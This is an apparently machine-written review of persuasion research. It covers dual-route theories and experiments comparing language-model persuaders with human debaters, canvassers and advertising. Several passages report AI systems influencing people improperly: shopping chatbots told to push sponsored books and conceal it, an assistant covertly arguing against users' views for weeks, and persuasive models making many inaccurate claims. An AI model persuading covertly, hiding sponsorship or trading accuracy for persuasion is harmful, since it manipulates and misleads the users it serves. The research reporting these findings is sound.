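# Persuasion and Social Influence in Language-Model Agents: Arguments, Surface Cues and Source Credibility

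## What are the central and peripheral routes to persuasion?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes, likes or does by communicating with them. Social psychologists have studied it for about a century, and for nearly all of that time the persuader was a person, sometimes acting through an advertisement or a recording. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now be either the persuader or the target.

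Suppose a charity's website has a chatbot that asks each visitor to give ten dollars toward malaria nets. The chatbot is the persuader, the party that tries to change a belief, attitude or action, and the visitor is the persuadee, the party it tries to influence. A language-model agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by conversing, using tools or dealing with other agents. The chatbot is such an agent if it works toward the donation over several turns, answering objections, looking up the charity's accounts and opening the payment page, but not if it only displays a fixed appeal.

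The visitor may also have an agent, such as an assistant that manages her giving budget. The persuadee is then a language model. The assistant might use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. It might also run on a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

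Suppose the visitor gives the ten dollars. She may have checked the chatbot's figures on what a net costs and how much illness it prevents, and judged them sound. Or she may have seen a famous doctor's name at the top of the page and considered nothing else. The charity receives the same money either way, but her reasons for her new opinion of it are quite different.

### The elaboration likelihood model

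The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built a theory on this difference and set it out in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). At the time, almost every variable that researchers had tested had raised persuasion in some experiments, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. Even an expert source, which ought to help, sometimes had no effect or backfired. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of such variables depends on how much the persuadee is thinking.

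They used the term "elaboration" for the amount of thought a persuadee gives to the arguments in a message. It ranges from no thought at all to checking every argument against what one already knows, and it depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the topic affects the persuadee personally, and in people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, a clear message and freedom from distraction. For example, a visitor may care a great deal about malaria but lack the ability to weigh the appeal's arguments because she is reading it on a crowded train in her third language.

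When a persuadee's motivation and ability to scrutinize a message are both high, persuasion tends to take the central route, where the outcome depends on the persuadee weighing the merits of the arguments. When either is low, persuasion tends to take the peripheral route, where the outcome depends on cues. A cue is a feature of a message or its source that can sway a persuadee who has not examined the argument. A doctor's name, for example, is a cue that works through source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the persuadee takes the source to be. The theory holds that cues have less influence as scrutiny of the arguments increases.

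People taking the peripheral route may still be thinking hard, though not about the subject itself. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with two students sitting an exam. One has studied and relates each question to what he knows of the subject. The other has not studied and relies on exam lore, such as the belief that "a" is seldom the right answer. The central route does not guarantee a correct answer either, since the student who studied can still reason badly, and someone with a stake in the issue may look only for thoughts that favour one side. Similarly, the length of a reasoning model's written reasoning is not in itself a measure of elaboration.

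The clearest evidence on ability comes from studies of distraction. Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1976 experiment in which students heard a case for halving their tuition fees while noting the position of an X on a screen. When the X appeared every fifteen seconds, only students who heard strong arguments favoured the cut. When it appeared every five seconds, the strength of the arguments no longer affected whether students favoured it.

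Petty and Cacioppo also predicted that attitude change by the central route would last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better. They reasoned that someone who weighs arguments has to return repeatedly to her existing beliefs on the topic, which ties the new opinion to them, whereas an opinion that rests on a doctor's name has only that one support. The evidence points this way, though not entirely cleanly. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had an experimenter telephone students, supposedly for a campus survey, about ten days after they had read a persuasive message. Among students who had little reason to think about the topic and had read a message from a likable speaker, the average shift in opinion had shrunk from 2.59 to 1.65 points on a 15-point scale. Among those who had expected to discuss the topic, it had held roughly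 steady.

A 1985 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague found a similar pattern over ten to fourteen days. But Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) point out in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that every strong message in that experiment came from a prestigious source and every weak one from an unimpressive source. Either the strength of the message or the prestige of its source may have contributed to the lasting opinions.

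### The crossed experiment of 1981

Both routes can lead to the same opinion, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by measuring how far the opinion moved. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) designed an experiment to distinguish them. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its academic policies, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Every student then listened on headphones to the same man arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

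The researchers varied personal relevance by saying that the new policies would start either the following year, when the students could face the exam themselves, or in ten years, after they had left. They varied source expertise by attributing the statement either to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or to a class at a local high school. They also varied the strength of the arguments. The strong version cited data showing, for example, that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length.

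Crossing the three variables gives eight groups. The table shows each group's average attitude toward the exam on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more support. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message scored −0.18.

| When the policy would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year (high relevance) | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year (high relevance) | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
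| In ten years (low relevance) | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years (low relevance) | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to take the exam supported it when the arguments were strong, and it made little difference whether the arguments were attributed to the Carnegie Commission or a high-school class. Weak arguments did not persuade these students, even when attributed to the Commission. Among students who would not have to take the exam, weak arguments attributed to the Commission produced a score of 0.25, nearly as high as the 0.40 for strong ones. Strong arguments attributed to the high-school class produced a score of −0.12, about the same as if the students had heard no arguments. Weak arguments attributed to the class produced the lowest score in the table.

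Averaged across the cells, support under high relevance was about 1.1 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones, and about 0.1 points higher with the expert source than with the non-expert. Under low relevance, the differences were about 0.3 points for argument strength and 0.7 for source expertise.

The design tests the route because a persuadee who does not think about the merits of eight arguments cannot tell eight good ones from eight bad ones in the same voice and at the same length. A difference in agreement between strong and weak arguments is therefore a sign of elaboration. Changing only the source would show that a cue can work, but not whether the persuadee had also weighed the arguments. Changing the number of arguments, as Chaiken had done the year before, is no better, because a listener can notice that a speaker has many points without considering any of them.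 Recall data support this reading, since students remembered about as many arguments under low relevance as under high, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement. The ten-year students had apparently taken in the arguments without judging them.

Some of the results are less tidy than textbook summaries suggest. Of the eight groups, only the two that heard strong arguments under high relevance differed reliably from the students who heard no message. Under low relevance, the expert's advantage was reliable on its own only when the arguments were weak. The students also judged the speaker partly by the message, which complicates the idea that source credibility is fixed in advance. On an 11-point scale, the Commission's name raised the speaker's perceived qualifications from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised them from 4.9 to 7.6.

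The overall pattern has held up. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983) found it again with a magazine advertisement, using sports celebrities in place of the Commission. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, which broadly confirmed the main prediction.

### One feature, several roles

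Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a particular persuadee judge the merits of the thing in question. Expertise or a stated reason can therefore be an argument for one reader and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement with two riders in mountain scenery above a list headed "20 reasons" to prefer the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar content may read and weigh the reasons. A teenage non-smoker may notice only that there are twenty, in which case the number acts as a cue. The role of the scenery also depends on the reader. To an older non-smoker it is a pleasant picture, but to a teenager who smokes for the image, the rugged look is close to being the point of the product, and thinking about it counts as central-route processing.

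The doctor's name on the donation page works like this too. It gives a visitor in a hurry a reason to stop reading, but for a careful visitor who cannot check the medical claims herself, a malaria specialist's review of them is evidence, and she may well ask what exactly he specialises in.

A feature can also affect persuasion by changing how much the persuadee thinks. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 experiment in which a socially attractive source led people to read more closely. This made the source more persuasive when its arguments were strong and less persuasive when they were weak. So there is no fixed list of cues, and researchers have to test what role a feature plays for a given persuadee.

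### Two modes or one process

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing is close to the central route. Heuristic processing means applying a simple learned rule, such as "experts can usually be believed" or "people agree with people they like". The main difference is that the two modes can operate at the same time, so an expert's name may make their arguments look better than they are. Chaiken tested the theory by giving students two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable administrator. The number of arguments influenced students who expected to discuss the topic, while likability influenced those who did not. However, the interactions needed to show that the two groups really differed were far from statistically significant, which is another reason the 1981 experiment is stronger evidence.

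The most radical objection is that there is only one route. According to Kruglanski and Thompson's "unimodel", people always reason from evidence to a conclusion by an if-then rule. "Freon destroys the ozone layer, and whatever does that should be banned" has the same form as "Dr. Smith is an expert, and experts are right". Pieces of evidence differ in how hard they are to process. In the 1981 experiment, the label naming the source was short and came first, while the arguments were long and came afterwards. Students with little at stake may have used the label because it took no effort. Kruglanski and Thompson judged the cue to be easier to process than the arguments in all thirteen prominent studies they examined from the two rival camps.

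The researchers then made the source's expertise harder to work out. Students at the University of Maryland read a full-page résumé of a man who was an expert either on university curricula or on physical education for young children, followed by his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. This time, expertise affected the students who might have to take the exam. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated the exam 0.22 when the curriculum expert backed it and −0.95 when the physical education expert did. Among students at no risk of taking the exam, expertise made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, the curriculum expert's advantage disappeared when students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind.

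This is a serious problem for the simple version of the two-route theory, in which a source's status sways only inattentive readers. It is less of a problem for Petty and Cacioppo's own version, which already allowed expertise to serve as evidence for a careful reader. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later comparison of their theory with the unimodel, defends their theory on these grounds and concludes that the unimodel explains nothing that theirs cannot. But if a feature can be a cue, an argument or a prompt to think harder, a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by picking the role that fits. Simply Psychology lists this among the main criticisms of the theory. Researchers can avoid the problem by stating in advance which role they expect a feature to play.

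Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, presents the unimodel as agreeing with its rivals about the amount of processing and differing only on whether there are two kinds. Whichever side is right, the objection means that experiments on people or language models should use cues and arguments that are about equally long and equally hard to follow. Otherwise the result may show only that a persuadee with little motivation prefers shorter material.

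### Principles of influence and persuasion knowledge

Working persuaders tend to think in terms of tactics. The best-known catalogue is that of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* (1984) described six principles, to which he later added unity. Applied to the donation chatbot, they look like this:

- Reciprocity: people return favours, so the chatbot offers a free guide to travel vaccines before it asks for money.
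- Commitment and consistency: people act in line with what they have already said or done, so it first asks whether the visitor thinks children should be safe from malaria.
- Social proof: people follow others, so it mentions how many visitors gave today.
- Liking: people say yes to those they like, so it is warm and pays compliments.
- Authority: people defer to experts, so it brings up the doctor.
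- Scarcity: people want what is running out, so it says that a donor will match gifts only until midnight.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, so it speaks "as fellow parents", which is an odd thing for a chatbot to say.

Most of these can serve as cues, and on Petty and Cacioppo's account they should work best on a persuadee who is not elaborating much. But the principles classify tactics without specifying the route by which they persuade, and some tactics can also supply a good argument. For example, a genuine matching offer that ends at midnight is a good reason to give today.

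People also learn to recognise such tactics. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, observed that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and methods and how to cope with them. (They call a persuader an "agent", but they don't mean software.) Persuasion knowledge is what the target of a message knows about persuasion tactics and the intent behind the message. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on the marketing literature, divides it into beliefs about which tactics marketers use, how those tactics affect people psychologically, how well they work, whether they are fair, and what goals each side has. People can also use this knowledge to persuade others.

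People who recognize an attempt to persuade them may interpret the message differently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of a social-media influencer. Followers who know that a company paid for a recommendation may start to question it, which moves them toward the central route, while those who don't know may rely on the influencer's looks or popularity. But people can also use a shortcut to dismiss a message, such as "This is a sales pitch, so I'll ignore it," and reject good arguments along with bad ones. Experiments are needed to test whether persuasion knowledge protects people or models.

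### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Hölbling and colleagues define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. Petty and Cacioppo used the word for the result, meaning any change of attitude that follows exposure to a message. Neither definition requires the message to be true, and a narrower term is useful for many purposes.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, and the distinction applies fairly easily to people too. A persuader supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, so that the target comes to prefer the requested action. A deceiver supplies false premises. A coercer threatens and imposes harm, and the target gives way to avoid it. A chatbot that accurately reports the price of a net is persuading,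 one that invents a clinical trial is deceiving, and one that threatens to publish a list of people who refused to give is coercing. An AI agent can be coerced even if it has no feelings, because another agent can put at risk the tools and performance scores it depends on. In practice the categories mix, as when a threat comes with a respectable-sounding justification.

These categories apply to both routes. A false cue, such as an invented doctor's title, works on visitors who are hardly reading. An invented trial result is a false argument, and it may mainly persuade visitors who read closely and follow the reasoning but cannot check the number.

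## How persuasive are AI agents compared with people?

For several years, the usual answer was that AI agents and people are about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 experiments and found AI agents as persuasive as people overall. Those agents included virtual assistants and robot journalists, and the paper came out too early to cover today's chatbots. But in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), recent language models were more persuasive than every group of people the researchers recruited, including a group of elite debaters with four world champions.

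### Live contests with human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on a 0–100 scale, chatted with a persuader (median 14 minutes), and rated the stance again. Software randomly matched persuadees with an AI model or with a human persuader who was online and waiting, and nobody told them which they had.

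A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Some people's ratings change when they answer the same question twice, or after any pleasant chat, so the figures below exclude the change measured in the control group.

The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was random crowd workers from the survey site Prolific, and the second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 others who competed in a four-round tournament. The third was debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues, earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The fourth was professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had already held a median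 of about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models shifted attitudes by about 13 points on average. All four of the AI's leads over humans are very unlikely to be due to chance. The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the random laypeople did, but no individual outperformed the AI. In the first two experiments, the highest human estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI also led on each of the ten issues, and its lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the stance.

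Most of the effect had faded when the researchers re-surveyed 2,782 of the persuadees in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still had a detectable lead of 1.5 points.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

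Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they coached 43 returning debaters in two four-hour sessions, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript.

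Coaching helped little, if at all. The debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1. (Its lead over the same group before coaching was 6.0 points when compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment. The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

The researchers' other approach was to limit the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In the first experiment, it had written 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI in the same experiment was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

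Slow typing seems to be the main reason expert persuaders lose to AI, but it probably doesn't fully explain why other people do. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it matched coached debaters, who moved people 9.7 points beyond the control chat. Random laypeople moved them only 4.7 points. Nobody tested the slowed AI directly against laypeople, but it would probably beat them by around five points.

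### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the large effects of length and speed to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They used an automated system to extract the claims from transcripts and check them by web search. Slowing the AI cut its average from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12. On 100-point scales, persuadees also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell only about half as much.

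Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The analysis used a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about the same gain in persuasion as going from 20 to 40. Human and AI persuaders did not reliably differ in effect after adjustment for the number of claims.

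This is suggestive, but a correlation across 13 averages can't establish a cause, and the handicap changed length, speed and number of claims at once. One comparison also fits the explanation badly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something besides claim density helped them.

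The claims did not need to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Persuadees were also poor at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with persuadees' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether each claim added some persuasive weight, whether making more claims raised the chance that one would matter to the listener, or whether people took a large number of claims as a cue that the case was strong.

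### Asking for donations

The fourth experiment used a setup similar to the charity chatbot described earlier. Persuadees chatted about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Each persuadee then decided how much of a £1 study bonus to give away.

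Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

So the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, at least when little is at stake. People were giving away real money, but it came from a £1 bonus they had just received. The canvassers may also be less persuasive when typing than when talking to people in person. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeal had a detectable effect on what they gave.

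### The meta-analysis that found no difference

These results seem to conflict with a meta-analysis that Hölbling and colleagues published in December 2025. It pooled 12 comparisons of language models with people, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.048 to 0.093, so the researchers found insufficient evidence of any overall difference. However, the results varied far more than chance would produce, so the near-zero average could combine studies in which the models were more persuasive with others in which people were.

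One possible explanation is that the models were older. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the ones they included used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two papers by an overlapping team at Yale provide the best test of this explanation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, compared a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students. On a five-point scale, the chat moved support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. In another experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements and may have done slightly worse.

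Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with four newer models. On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points and the human advocate's video raised it by 13.5. The newer chatbots also wrote much more, with a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 258 and 281 in the earlier experiments. The instructions had changed too, from an emphasis on rapport and listening to either a plain request to persuade or a request to use information. The apparent improvement over earlier models may reflect greater persuasiveness per word, or it may mainly reflect the extra length.

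Another candidate is the format. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message instead of a dialogue. These included comparisons from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which used messages of under 200 words from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, which was not in the meta-analysis, human researchers and 24 language models all had to write between 150 and 250 words. A single message of limited length is a fair way to compare writing, but it removes the AI's advantage in volume and its chance to answer objections.

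Dialogue seems to help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a static AI message. Hölbling and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two formats when they tested format alone. They found a large difference when they also accounted for the model and the topic, but they warn that this analysis may be overfitted, since it fitted six parameters to 12 data points. Dialogue can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude chats that only tied with the videos were also dialogues.

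How persuasive an AI seems also depends on the people it is compared with. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had tied with the teacher's video, but against crowd workers who earned a bonus for steering quiz takers toward a given answer. The quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the crowd workers 59.9%. The tasks were quite different, but a video that researchers picked because it had worked well before is probably harder to beat than a crowd worker improvising in a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues' human opponents were unusually strong, however, so weak opponents cannot explain their results.

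Newer models and longer conversations probably both contributed. No one has yet separated the two effects by testing an old model and a new one at the same conversation length against the same people. For now, the meta-analysis is a reasonable summary of early models and short messages, but a poor guide to how a recent model performs in a live conversation.

### Choosing a book from a sales agent

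Most of this evidence concerns political opinions, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied shopping. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, to receive afterward. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping agent running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

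Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct guesses, counting participants who reported no bias as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
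| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them, and the five models did not differ reliably. With the labels and warning, the share was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

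The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books, but praise predicted sales less well than attaching caveats to the alternatives or describing them without enthusiasm. The chatbots rarely made up information outright. These findings are associations because the models chose their tactics in response to each customer, and customers who were easy to steer may have prompted different tactics.

Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction, which seems too strong. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot did not value their choice noticeably less than others did, but most people in every condition preferred the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share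 keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions.

The experiment is good evidence that a shopping agent can redirect choices between similar products. It did not compare the agent with a human salesperson. Because participants were choosing a free book, it also can't show whether an agent could persuade people to spend their own money on something they didn't want.

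### Outside the experiment

Persuaders and persuadees in these conversations were strangers communicating by text. Human persuaders may do better in person or over the phone, where a listener can hear hesitation or warmth. A friend or family doctor also starts with trust that an AI or a hired debater lacks. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so human persuaders could not paste in prepared material, as a campaign worker answering messages might.

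A larger problem is that nearly all the participants were paid to hold the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations among people whose assistant had stayed neutral.

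Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations toward economics. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still just 0.068. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 when the persuasion was open, and some of their effect may have worn off before the final survey. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, so there were probably more chances to persuade them than in ordinary use.

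Repeated contact could make an AI more persuasive as people come to trust it, or less persuasive as they learn to discount it. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of discounting. Claude's influence declined over a ten-question quiz in which some of the advice was deliberately wrong, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

Finally, participants in these experiments heard only one side. Hackenburg and colleagues describe elections and court cases as contests of persuasion, but their AI and human persuaders never argued against each other in front of the same person. Voters usually hear from both campaigns, and shoppers can ask a second assistant. Making 37 claims may be much less effective when a rival can point out which ones are false.

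## Are people moved by an AI's arguments or by its surface?

AI persuaders that make more factual claims tend to change more minds, but it is not yet clear whether people weigh those claims or only notice how many there are. The most detailed evidence on claims comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 UK adults.

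### Claims and accuracy in the Levers study

Participants rated a political stance on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation, as in the later contests with human persuaders. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model (19 in all, from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3), its extra training for persuasion, its access to personal information about the participant, and the strategy in its instructions.

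The model was told to use different strategies, such as presenting plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or drawing out the participant's views before arguing. In a basic version, it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The fact-heavy instructions worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic version. Appealing to moral values and drawing out views first did worse than the basic version. Personal information added only about 0.4 points.

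The researchers measured claim density, which the paper calls "information density", by having GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in total. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, though its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. In a broader analysis of all the conditions, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

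The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so their results are better evidence than a comparison of wordy and terse conversations. But telling a model to use facts may also change its tone and how confident it sounds, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The 500 conversations whose settings the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved people 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. They had 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared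 with 16%.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information also did not increase persuasion, but this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

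### Weighing the claims or counting them

The people who changed their minds may have weighed the facts the AI gave them (the central route), or they may have been swayed by the number of arguments, which is a classic peripheral cue. We can't tell which from a count of claims. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Students with little at stake agreed more when there were nine, even if the arguments were weak. Among students with something at stake, extra arguments increased agreement only if they were strong.

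The accuracy results can't show whether people are moved by an AI's arguments or by its surface either. If people are persuaded as much by false claims as by true ones, they may be ignoring the claims, or they may be thinking hard about claims they can't verify.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by extending the crossed test of 1981. Suppose a chatbot argues that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The researchers would independently vary:

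- the number of claims, say 5 or 20, in conversations of the same total length
- their validity as reasons, so that the claims either support the charge (traffic fell in similar cities) or are beside the point (the scheme would need 400 cameras)
- the listener's involvement, by saying that the charge would start next year in the listener's own city or in a distant one

If people weigh the claims, 20 relevant ones should persuade the local drivers more than 5, while 20 irrelevant ones should add little or even put them off. If people use the number of claims as a cue, those with nothing at stake should be more persuaded by 20 claims than by 5, whether or not the claims are relevant. Each prediction could hold for a different group of listeners, as happened in the 1984 study. The irrelevant claims should be about as easy to follow as the relevant ones. Otherwise, Kruglanski and Thompson's objection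 about processing difficulty would apply to this experiment too.

Neither the Levers study nor the 2026 contests with human persuaders varied these variables independently. People who talked to the slowed-down AI received fewer arguments, so the effect of the arguments' content can't be separated from the effect of their number.

### What the persuader says and how the listener thinks

Researchers have also tried to infer the route from the text. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined which persuasive techniques language models use when nobody asks them to persuade. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into opening questions, covering marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or anecdotal. For comparison, they collected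 the most upvoted human replies to the same posts.

Another model then labelled the techniques in each reply, using a list of 40. It found at least one in all but 3 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63% of 372 human replies. The most common, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of AI replies and 23% of human ones. The people relied more on negative emotion and testimony from non-experts, and sometimes appealed to social norms or made threats. The models departed from their usual style on mental health, where 53% of their replies included encouragement.

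When the models were instructed to persuade, they used even more logic, and the share of replies inviting the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. This is an odd combination for the central route, which depends on the user's own reasoning.

Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models persuade mainly through the central route, while humans lean toward the peripheral one. These routes describe how a persuadee processes a message, and the study had no human persuadees. A reader may accept a logical argument because it looks rigorous, without following it. Testimony from a stranger can also be evidence, for example when someone choosing a medication wants to know what its side effects feel like. The researchers caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades. Their audit is useful evidence of what people encounter when they ask a chatbot for advice,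 but not of how they process it.

A study of comments on AI-generated rumours has a similar problem, although its comments came from real people. In *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model*, Hou (2025) collected 11,942 comments from Chinese video platforms and news sites in July 2024, about rumours such as a fake video of the Hanging Monastery, a cliffside temple, collapsing. Two coders classified 90.5% of the comments as peripheral and 9.5% as central. Hou concludes that realistic AI content reduces people's ability and motivation to think carefully.

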